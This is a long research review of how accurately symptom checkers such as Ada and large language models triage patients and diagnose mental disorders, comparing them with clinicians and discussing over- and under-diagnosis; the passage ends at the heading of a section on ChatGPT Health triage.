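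When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

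A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of users' conversations with the models, depending on the model, well below what the models achieved alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 of the users had left out important information in their first message. Only seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

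Users also had trouble choosing between the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better.

Doctors usually find out what a patient has left out by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests on ready-written cases skip the stage at which the patient's problem is worked out. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

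Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results on a scenario did not predict real people's results on it. This is a reason to test chatbots with people, even though simulations are much cheaper.

In both the British and German trials, chatbot advice did not improve people's choice of care. Both trials used models from 2024, and people with real symptoms may put more effort into a conversation than paid participants do. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on cases that already include those details would not prove it.

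A larger trial could help, although its models are also from before 2026. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people in China between April and July 2025. Participants judged a vignette, used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and judged it again. The entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results. The trial excluded people in the chatbot group who finished in under six minutes, but the cutoff for the search group was three minutes. This could favour the chatbot if it removed more of the careless participants from that group.

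### What people report doing

Surveys cover real decisions, but they rely on people's own accounts and rarely record what the chatbot advised. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) notes that studies of symptom assessment mostly measured what people intended to do. In experiments, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

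Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Thirty of them (48%) said they had followed its advice, and 12 (19%) had checked it against another source. Among search engine users, 63% had followed what they found and 50% had checked it. Chatbot users seem to have been less likely both to act on the information and to check it. With only 63 people, the 48% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Much of what they had asked about was also diet or fitness.

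*Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports that more than half of recent users had researched health questions with AI before or after a doctor's appointment.

People seem less likely to see a professional after asking AI about their mental health than after asking about their physical health. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later saw a health care provider, while 42% of those who had asked about their mental health later saw a mental health professional. These figures come from 407 and 234 people, with margins of error of six and eight points respectively, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. More than half of the adults under 30 who had asked AI about their mental health, or 16% of all adults under 30, did not then see a doctor or mental health professional.

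## How well do symptom checkers identify mental disorders?

Most tests of symptom checkers have focused on physical illness, but two studies at the University of Mainz in Germany tested Ada on mental disorders. The researchers chose Ada partly because it covers many psychiatric conditions.

### Textbook cases entered by therapists, students and laypeople

*Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Jungmann, Klan and colleagues, 2019) tested Ada on 20 cases from psychiatry and clinical psychology textbooks, 12 about adults and eight about children or adolescents. Two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople each read every case and entered the symptoms into Ada. The researchers compared the condition Ada ranked most likely with the textbook diagnosis. Although the title calls Ada a chatbot, the app worked from a medical database and asked an average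 of 34 questions per case.

Ada's first suggestion was correct for 68% of the adult entries and 42% of the entries about children and adolescents. The results also differed between users:

| User group | Adult cases: first suggestion correct | Kappa | Adult cases: correct when other suggestions count | Child and adolescent cases: first suggestion correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapists | 79% | 0.78 | 92% | 56% | 0.53 |
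| Psychology students | 58% | 0.55 | 88% | 44% | 0.41 |
| Laypeople | 63% | 0.60 | 71% | 31% | 0.29 |

The psychotherapists got better results than the laypeople, but this is weak evidence that expertise improves Ada's results. On adult cases, the difference was two cases out of 12, and the groups' confidence intervals overlap. With only two people in each group, one unusually careful or careless user could account for the difference. One of the psychotherapists was also the paper's first author, who may have known the cases better than the other users. The students rated their knowledge of mental disorders much higher than the laypeople rated theirs, yet on adult cases Ada's first suggestion was right slightly less often for the students than for the laypeople.

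The user's expertise may still affect the result, because the user decides which complaint to enter and how to word it. The textbook case of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) opens with the child's fears, such as seeing ghosts, and describes the typical signs only later. The case of separation anxiety opens with the parents' troubled relationship. A therapist would probably recognise which details matter for the diagnosis, while a layperson might enter whatever comes first. People in the British chatbot trial similarly left important symptoms out of their messages.

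Expertise could not make up for gaps in the app. None of the six users got Ada to suggest separation anxiety or selective mutism, in which a child speaks in some settings but not in others. For a child with enuresis (wetting), Ada used adult terms such as "stress incontinence", which the researchers accepted as correct. On average, laypeople got the right first suggestion for only 2.5 of the eight child and adolescent cases, so parents should be especially cautious about Ada's suggestions for children.

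Textbook cases are also easier than real ones because they are written to illustrate a particular diagnosis and include the patient's history as well as the current symptoms.

### Patients in a psychotherapy clinic

Hennemann, Kuhn and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders*, tested Ada with 49 adults who described their own symptoms. Between August 2019 and December 2020, these patients used version 3.1.2 of the app while they waited for their first appointment at the Mainz psychotherapy clinic. The researchers asked them to focus on the mental health symptoms that troubled them most. Therapists then diagnosed them over several sessions using a structured interview, which has a fixed set of questions about each disorder. Neither the patients nor the therapists saw Ada's suggestions until the diagnosis was complete.

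Ada's first suggestion matched one of the therapist's diagnoses for 25 of the 49 patients (51%), and at least one of its first five suggestions did for 34 (69%). With so few patients, the true figure for the first suggestion could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 64%. The scoring was also generous, because patients had two diagnoses on average and a match with any one of them counted. Ada identified an average of 0.8 diagnoses per patient.

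Hennemann and colleagues also calculated how well Ada recognised the three most common groups of disorders. Affective disorders include depression and bipolar disorder. Somatoform disorders involve distressing physical symptoms without an adequate medical explanation. The researchers included related conditions, such as fibromyalgia and irritable bowel syndrome, in this group.

| Disorder group | Suggestions counted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement (AC1) |
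|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | First only | 65% | 67% | 0.32 |
| Affective | First five | 71% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Anxiety | First only | 21% | 84% | 0.15 |
| Anxiety | First five | 43% | 46% | −0.09 |
| Somatoform | First only | 22% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Somatoform | First five | 33% | 85% | 0.65 |

The symptom checker Ada listed an anxiety disorder as its first suggestion for only about one in five of the patients who had one. An anxiety disorder appeared among its first five suggestions for 43% of patients who had one and 54% of patients who did not, so its appearance there was not evidence that a patient had the disorder.

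The instructions may explain part of this. Two thirds of the patients had more than one diagnosis, and someone with both depression and panic disorder might have entered only their low mood. Ada assesses one set of complaints at a time, so it would have had little reason to suggest panic disorder. But people at home probably use Ada in much the same way and would miss the same diagnoses.

The highest agreement in the table, 0.76 for somatoform disorders, is misleading. Nine patients had a somatoform disorder and 40 did not. Ada listed one first for two of the nine and two of the 40, so it was right about 40 of the 49 patients, or 82%. An app that never suggested a somatoform disorder would also have been right about 40.

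The agreement score hides this because it is not an ordinary kappa. Hennemann and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which has the same basic formula:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa bases its estimate on how often each rater gives each answer. The therapists diagnosed no somatoform disorder in 40 of the 49 patients, and Ada did not list one first for 45, so they would agree about 76% of the time by chance. AC1 estimates chance agreement at only 23%, because it assumes that raters seldom agree by chance when a condition is rare. With an observed agreement of 82%, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is about 0.22. An app that never suggested a somatoform disorder would have an AC1 of 0.78, slightly higher than Ada's.

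The published percentages also imply kappas of about 0.29 for affective disorders (depression and related conditions) and 0.05 for anxiety disorders. By this measure, Ada's first suggestion agreed with the therapists slightly better than chance on affective disorders and barely better than chance on anxiety disorders.

Ada also had trouble judging how severe a depression was. Among 23 patients with depression, its first suggestion gave the right severity for ten.

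The patients had lived with their symptoms for an average of eight years, and about half had been in psychotherapy before. They may have been better at describing their problems than someone who is unwell for the first time. But none of them had used Ada before.

### How often clinicians agree with each other

Only one therapist diagnosed each patient in Mainz, and psychiatric diagnoses differ considerably between clinicians. Another therapist might therefore have agreed with the Ada app in some of the cases that appear to be its errors.

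*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports how well clinicians agreed on diagnoses at 11 academic centres that were testing draft criteria for the American diagnostic manual. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. For adults, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. The last two are among the conditions people are most likely to suspect in themselves. For children and adolescents, clinicians agreed fairly well on autism (0.69) and ADHD (0.61), but no better on depression than they did for adults.

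Overlap between disorders is one reason for the low figures. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem, and another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the rest. Agreement also varies between clinics; for bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at a centre in San Antonio.

Other research gives higher figures. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) combined 93 studies and found average kappas of 0.60 for PTSD, 0.65 for anxiety disorders, 0.70 for psychotic disorders and 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Results varied widely between studies. Study design probably explains some of the difference from the American trials, since clinicians agree more easily when they use structured questions or rate the same recorded interview. Revised criteria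 may also help. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano, 2018) reports better agreement under the World Health Organization's newer guidelines than earlier studies found under the previous ones.

In everyday practice, clinicians mostly use open interviews and rarely structured ones, according to *Evaluating the Construct Validity and Sensitivity to Change* (2025), a study of diagnostic software for clinics. The two methods often lead to different diagnoses. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia* pooled 13 studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and found a mean kappa of 0.41 for agreement between the two. A symptom checker could therefore match a structured interview and still contradict the user's doctor.

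Doctors often disagree about psychiatric diagnoses even when they have identical information. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries each diagnosed one or two of nine written cases. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle many raters, was 0.48. Agreement was not significantly higher among more experienced doctors.

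The doctors gave the reference diagnosis in 66% of their answers, close to Ada's 68% on the adult textbook cases. But the doctors were given different cases, so these figures don't show that Ada is as good as a doctor. Four of the doctors' nine cases involved schizophrenia or a related disorder, and only 37% to 54% of the doctors gave the reference diagnosis for these, compared with an average of about 84% for the other five. In one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% of the doctors diagnosed OCD instead. Boberg and colleagues think that doctors often focused on a prominent symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis. A person using a symptom checker could easily make the same mistake when choosing which symptoms to enter.

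The clinic results also allow a rough comparison with agreement between clinicians. Ada's kappa of about 0.29 for affective disorders is close to the 0.28 between two American clinicians for major depression. But Ada's task was easier, because it only had to suggest some affective disorder, while the clinicians had to agree on a specific one. For anxiety disorders, Ada's kappa of 0.05 is below the clinicians' in both the American trials and the pooled studies. Disagreement between clinicians may account for some of Ada's misses on depression, but probably not most of its misses on anxiety.

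### People the Mainz studies left out

Hennemann and colleagues excluded people in an acute state such as psychosis and anyone who reported acute suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire. Patients also stopped using Ada before its results appeared, so the study did not test Ada's advice on urgency. The study therefore does not show whether Ada would send a suicidal person to emergency care.

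*The Current State and Validity of Digital Assessment Tools for Psychiatry* (Martin-Key, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 28 studies of online questionnaires and similar tools, but excluded studies of people in acute crisis. The tools' sensitivity ranged from 32% to 100% and their specificity from 37% to 100%, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias. At least one author was affiliated with Psyomics, which develops digital mental health assessments.

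The review's search ended in October 2021. *Evidence for Digital Mental Health Assessment Tools in the Post–COVID-19 Era* is a January 2026 protocol for a new review of studies published since then, covering all age groups. Ada may also have changed in the years since the Mainz patients used it, so its current version may do better or worse.

The Mainz studies also did not test Ada on anyone without a mental disorder. Every textbook case had a diagnosis, and the clinic study excluded patients whose therapist found none. Ada's specificity figures therefore measure how often it avoided suggesting, say, an anxiety disorder to someone with a different disorder, not how often it would suggest a disorder to someone who is sad after a breakup or nervous before an exam.

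*The Diagnostic Validity and Reliability of an Internet-Based Clinical Assessment Program*, an older Australian study by Nguyen, Klein and colleagues (2015), comes closer to answering that question. It tested e-PASS, a psychiatric symptom checker that covers 21 disorders and skips questions that do not apply. The researchers recruited 616 adults who had come to the program's website, and interviewers who did not know the e-PASS results telephoned 158 of them. Like the Mainz team, the researchers encouraged people in acute distress to postpone taking part. The program also advises users who report suicidal thoughts to stop and contact a more suitable service, according to *Anxiety Online*, a study of the virtual clinic that runs it.

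The program gives a "clinical" result when a person meets all the criteria for a disorder with enough distress, and a "subclinical" result when symptoms are significant but fall short of that. Nguyen and colleagues checked what would happen if subclinical results also counted as positive:

| Disorder | Clinical results only: sensitivity / specificity | Positive predictive value | Subclinical results included: sensitivity / specificity | Positive predictive value |
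|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 86% / 79% | 61% | 98% / 38% | 38% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 78% / 68% | 45% | 92% / 40% | 34% |
| Panic disorder | 71% / 91% | 69% | 89% / 72% | 48% |
| PTSD | 75% / 92% | 45% | 92% / 62% | 17% |
| OCD | 36% / 97% | 56% | 79% / 81% | 28% |

For depression, the lower threshold identified 43 of the 44 people who had it, five more than the higher threshold did. But it also wrongly flagged 71 people who did not have depression, 47 more than the higher threshold did.

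These figures are approximate, partly because only 12 of the people interviewed had PTSD and only 14 had OCD. Participants also saw their e-PASS results before the interview, which may have influenced what they told the interviewer. When 39 people took e-PASS again within 25 days, eight moved into or out of a clinical result for depression, although some may really have improved or worsened in between.

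A shorter questionnaire can produce even more false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier 15-question screening tool with a sensitivity of at least 72% for every disorder it covered, but a positive predictive value of only 11% to 51%.

The people who tried e-PASS had come to a website that offered treatment for anxiety, and 28% of those interviewed had major depression. If 1,000 people from a group in which 5% had major depression used it, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 43 of the 50 people with the disorder. It would also flag about 200 of the 950 without it, so fewer than one in five of the people it flagged would have the disorder.

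## Do language models over-diagnose mental disorders?

A language model over-diagnoses when it names a disorder that the person does not have. On textbook cases, models often over-diagnosed by adding a second or third disorder to a correct one. On people's own accounts of their lives, the models also missed disorders. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than the leading models of December 2026.

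### Extra diagnoses on textbook cases

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, tested three models on vignettes from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a book of teaching cases for the American diagnostic manual. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, identifies the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers set aside some of the 93 vignettes to refine their instructions.

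GPT-4o did best when the researchers simply asked for diagnoses. Its sensitivity was 76.7%, but its positive predictive value was 40.4%, so it gave about three wrong diagnoses for every two correct ones.

The researchers then adapted decision trees from a professional handbook on telling disorders apart. They asked the model a series of yes-or-no questions about the case instead of asking for a diagnosis, and the answers led to one. GPT-4o's positive predictive value rose to 65.3%, or about one wrong diagnosis for every two correct ones. Its sensitivity fell to 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Across six experiments, the trees removed many wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. Positive predictive value rose in all six, and sensitivity fell significantly in four.

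### How a decision tree rules a diagnosis out

In an invented case, a 29-year-old woman's partner left her six weeks ago. Since then she has felt low on most days, slept badly and been tired. She worries about paying the rent alone and has missed several shifts at work. She still enjoys seeing her sister, and her appetite and concentration are normal.

A model that is free to list whatever seems to fit might name major depression, generalised anxiety disorder, insomnia disorder and adjustment disorder, which is an unusually strong or disabling reaction to a stressful event. A simplified decision tree would check each one:

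1. Could a drug, a medicine or a physical illness explain the symptoms? No, so the questions continue.
2. Has she had at least five of the nine symptoms of depression during the same two weeks? No, she has three: low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. This rules out major depression.
3. Has she worried excessively for at least six months? No, only for six weeks. This rules out generalised anxiety disorder.
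4. Has she slept badly at least three nights a week for three months? No. This rules out insomnia disorder.
5. Did the symptoms start within three months of a stressful event, and do they cause marked distress or disrupt her life? Yes. Adjustment disorder remains.

The tree makes the model count symptoms and weeks before it can name a disorder, so it can miss a disorder when the vignette omits symptoms. If the woman had felt worthless and lost her appetite but the vignette didn't mention this, the answer to the second question would still be no, and the tree would wrongly rule out depression.

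The model also has to interpret the questions correctly. Dolan reports that the models at first confused substance use with the side effects of medicines, and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel foreign to the person having them. The researchers had to reword the questions until the models applied them correctly.

### Reasoning models and a self-check

A second study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), tested newer models on 106 vignettes from the same book. It compared two standard models with two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer.

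The study also tested a self-check, in which the researchers showed a model two of the diagnoses it had listed at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the case better. The self-check could only remove diagnoses.

The book gives 163 diagnoses for the 106 vignettes. The models did as follows:

| Model | Self-check | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
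|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | No | 124 | 133 | 39 | 77% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Yes | 121 | 79 | 42 | 75% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | No | 127 | 86 | 36 | 79% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | Yes | 121 | 67 | 42 | 77% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | No | 125 | 108 | 38 | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | Yes | 120 | 72 | 43 | 73% | 64% |
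| o3-pro (reasoning) | No | 135 | 48 | 28 | 82% | 76% |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | Yes | 126 | 40 | 37 | 78% | 78% |

The percentages are averages across vignettes, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the counts. Reasoning models had a significantly higher positive predictive value than standard ones, and the self-check also raised it significantly. Neither the type of model nor the self-check significantly changed sensitivity.

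The self-check seems to help most when a model gives long lists of diagnoses. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and three correct ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, but eight wrong and nine correct ones from o3-pro's. This difference could be due to chance, because the interaction between model type and the self-check was not significant.

Over-diagnosis on these cases seems to be falling as models improve. When asked directly, GPT-4o had a positive predictive value of 40%, GPT-4.1 57% and o3-pro, released in June 2025, 76%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of vignettes. The models may also have seen the book in training, although none could reproduce a sentence from it. Sarma has received fees or other support from several companies, including OpenAI, which makes o3-pro.

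### Newer models and the format of the case

Fong, Carollo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, also found that a newer model did better. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 case descriptions of 46 real patients, nearly all written in Italian. They presented each case as a narrative and as a bulleted outline, and tried three sets of instructions. Two psychologists scored the main diagnosis as 1 if it matched the psychiatrist's, 0.5 if it was closely related and 0 if it was wrong.

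GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.73 and 0.88, and GPT-5.1 between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the format and instruction. The format made no significant difference for either model, though GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher on narratives with all three instructions. The instruction didn't matter for GPT-5.1 but mattered a little for GPT-3.5, which did best when simply asked for a diagnosis.

These scores cover only the main diagnosis, and every patient had one. The newer model identified the main disorder more accurately, but the scores don't measure whether it added fewer wrong diagnoses. They are also weak evidence of how accurately a model would diagnose from a patient's own message, since both formats contained the same clinical information.

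### Diagnosing without enough information

People who describe their problems to a chatbot usually leave out much of what a psychiatrist would want to know. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such gaps, using English translations of 1,048 patient notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists judged that about 9% of the notes did not contain enough information for a diagnosis.

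Researchers told nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to make a diagnosis only if the evidence was sufficient. Most of the models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that psychiatrists considered too incomplete to diagnose, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral 3.1 24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information.

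In another part of the study, the models saw each note one section at a time, with no instruction to ask for more information. When the first section was not enough, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more in over half of the cases and GPT-5.4 in about a quarter. Diagnoses made too early were less accurate than those made with enough information.

A premature diagnosis can still be correct, and these were hospital patients with serious problems. A false diagnosis is probably more likely when the person may have no disorder. *DIPSY* (2026), a test based on simulated interviews, therefore scores evidence separately from accuracy. It measures how far the facts a model has gathered meet the criteria for its diagnosis.

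### Cases on the border between two disorders

Some cases contain plenty of information but fit more than one disorder. For *MENTALBENCH*, Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 23 disorders with psychiatrists' help and used language models to turn them into 24,750 invented cases. One rule distinguishes bipolar disorder from major depression in people who have had both depression and periods of elevated mood. The diagnosis is bipolar disorder if the manic symptoms together meet the criteria for an episode, and major depression otherwise.

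The cases came in four types. The first was a complete medical chart, and the second a patient's own account with some symptoms missing. In the third, two disorders remained plausible, and a model had to select both. In the fourth, an added detail ruled one of them out. The table shows the percentage of cases that six of the models got exactly right:

| Model | Complete chart | Partial self-report | Two disorders plausible | One ruled out |
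|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 84% | 53% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90% | 78% | 55% | 3% |

The first four are closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. They tended to select only one disorder when two were plausible. Gemma and Qwen, which are open models that anyone can download, tended to select both disorders even when the case ruled one out.

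All the models did well on the fourth type once the researchers told them that only one answer was correct, a hint that real users cannot give. The models seem to have learned the criteria but have trouble judging how many diagnoses the evidence supports.

Song and colleagues define under-diagnosis as selecting only one of two plausible disorders. This differs from missing a disorder that a patient has, because the case doesn't establish which of the two is right. But it could still mislead a user. For example, someone with depression and a few days of unusual energy might be told only about depression, when bipolar disorder is also possible.

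### Personality disorders in people's life stories

The clearest evidence of missed diagnoses comes from long accounts in which people describe their lives rather than list symptoms. *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of seven Polish interviews, each 50 to 70 minutes long. Three speakers had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and self-image. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves a strong need for admiration and a sense of being special. The seventh was a healthy volunteer.

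Sixteen models and model settings, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read every transcript three times. Six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists read the transcripts once. Both groups named a diagnosis and rated how severe the problem was. Google's two Gemini Pro models averaged 65.5% across the two tasks, and the professionals averaged 43.6%.

| Diagnosis | Recognised by models | Recognised by professionals |
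|---|---|---|
| Borderline personality disorder | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| No disorder | 87.5% | 60.0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro recognised any of the three narcissistic patients, and each recognised only one. Most of the models got 12 of their 21 diagnoses right. A model would get that score by recognising the borderline patients and the healthy volunteer every time but never the narcissistic patients.

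The models often diagnosed the narcissistic patients with a different disorder. The published percentages imply that they wrongly diagnosed borderline personality disorder 53 times, at least 47 of them in narcissistic patients. Such an error over-diagnoses one disorder and under-diagnoses another. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid the word "narcissism" because it sounds like a moral judgement.

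Seven transcripts are too few to show how common these errors are. The professionals are also a weak benchmark, because their diagnoses agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.11) and they didn't meet the patients, as they would in practice. Their published percentages also fit five respondents better than six.

### Anxiety in people who are coping

A person can have a disorder and still work, see friends and cope with daily life. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models miss such people. They gave five models transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms. Each participant also had a structured diagnostic interview, which supplied the reference labels.

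| Condition | Participants who had it | Accuracy of always answering "no" | LLaMA 3 | DeepSeek | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 73% | 65% | 62% | 49% | 72% | 68% |
| Major depression | 15% | 85% | 80% | 78% | 77% | 86% | 85% |
| PTSD | 23% | 77% | 65% | 73% | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 48% | 65% | 59% | 62% | 57% | 65% |

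The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with the third column. A program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than all five models for anxiety, and within a percentage point of the best model for depression.

To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed some disorders, Zhu and colleagues counted keywords in the short explanations it gave for its answers. When it missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation contained an average of 1.28 references to coping, support or normal functioning, compared with 0.74 when it recognised one. When it missed depression, its explanation mentioned problems with daily functioning an average of 0.16 times, compared with 0.57 when it recognised it. The model's answers therefore seem to have depended partly on how well people were managing. That is reasonable up to a point, but someone who is very distressed by panic attacks can have a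 disorder even if they never miss work.

The evidence is weaker for PTSD, because references to coping were about equally common whether or not the model missed it. Zhu and colleagues also found more symptom words in the explanations when the model missed anxiety or PTSD, and concluded that it often detected symptoms but gave them too little weight. But a keyword count can include symptoms that an explanation describes as absent. One example in the paper cites no clear reports of low mood, loss of pleasure or hopelessness, which a simple count would record as three symptoms. A model's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its answer.

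Other evidence suggests that spotting symptoms is not the main difficulty. According to idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), a German research announcement, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rated individual symptoms in three interviews with 72% accuracy. The 108 clinicians in the comparison group, most of them early in their careers, averaged 68%. The study did not ask anyone for a diagnosis, which involves weighing symptoms against functioning.

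### When models err in each direction

GPT-4o made opposite errors in different tests. More than half of the diagnoses it gave on the textbook vignettes were wrong, but on the Polish life stories it called a patient with a personality disorder healthy in 10 of 18 readings.

The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. The textbook vignettes pack many symptoms into a few paragraphs, and the prompt in Sarma's second study requested a list of diagnoses and stated that the patient had at least one. The life stories were long and included much that was unrelated to illness, and their prompts didn't state that the person had a disorder. Models seem to name too many disorders when the text is dense with symptoms, the prompt implies an illness, or facts that would rule a disorder out are missing. They seem to name too few when people mention their difficulties in passing, appear to be coping,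 or have a disorder that the model rarely names. This explanation is tentative because no study here changed these conditions one at a time.

If this is right, the same chatbot could make opposite errors for two people with the same problem. When one lists her symptoms and asks which disorder she has, the chatbot is more likely to include a disorder she doesn't have. The other talks about a difficult year, mentions that his job and marriage are fine, and never uses a clinical word, so the chatbot is more likely to miss his diagnosis.

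### Worried people who have no disorder

The textbook studies cannot show how often a chatbot would give a diagnosis to someone who is worried but well. Only one of the 106 vignettes in Sarma's second study had no diagnosis, so nearly all the wrong diagnoses went to people who had some other disorder. A model that could not answer "no disorder" would have missed only one vignette for that reason, but it would be wrong about every healthy person who consulted it. The Mainz studies of the symptom checker Ada had the same limitation.

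Every model gave at least one false diagnosis for the single vignette without a disorder. This is weak evidence of over-diagnosis, because the instruction stated that there was something to diagnose. Sarma warns that the results may not apply to groups in which disorders are less common, such as internet users who self-diagnose.

MentalBench could make over-diagnosis worse if developers used it to improve their models. Its partial self-reports deliberately contain too few symptoms for a diagnosis, such as three when major depression requires five, yet the model must choose a disorder to be marked correct. This makes sense if the patient forgot to mention the other symptoms, but it would reward a false diagnosis if the user had only those three.

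Some tests include people without a disorder. The models in the Polish study recognised the healthy volunteer in 42 of 48 readings, but this was one person, who had reported no symptoms and was not asking for a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues tested a much larger group of 555 people, almost half of whom had no current disorder. They report accuracy rather than specificity, but we can still calculate a minimum number of false alarms for one model. GPT-4o Mini was wrong about anxiety in 51% of cases, or about 283 people. Only 150 participants had an anxiety disorder, so even if it missed all of them, it must have wrongly flagged about 133 of the other 405. However, GPT-4o Mini is a small model from 2024, and some of those 405 people had another disorder.

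These participants had not asked whether they were ill, either. Online posts are closer to what people might write to a chatbot. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compared two models' ratings of the distress in such posts with ratings by community members. The models sometimes inferred problems with daily life that the writer had not described, and sometimes rated the distress too low, for example because weeks of anxiety had ended well. The study examined distress rather than diagnosis, but it suggests that both kinds of error also occur with everyday writing.

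Studies of real-time use are rare. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, of which 14 used existing data, 13 used vignettes or other simulations, and only two collected new data from participants.

A test for worried healthy people also needs a definition of over-diagnosis. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers simulated counselling, defines "overpathologizing" as treating normal emotions as signs of illness. Its mildest example is speculating that an everyday experience might point to a personality disorder. A more serious one is using a single disorder to explain many unrelated difficulties. The most serious is recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on little evidence, which some symptom checker audits would have counted as safe advice.

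## Do chatbots miss medical emergencies, or does the test make them seem to?

ChatGPT Health is a version of ChatGPT for health questions that users can connect to their medical records. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026, and two days later a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice. The team's paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A team in Sydney then gave the same emergency cases to six other models. Their under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the case and what form of answer they asked for. The test's format therefore greatly affects the measured rate, but it doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses.

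### The test of ChatGPT Health

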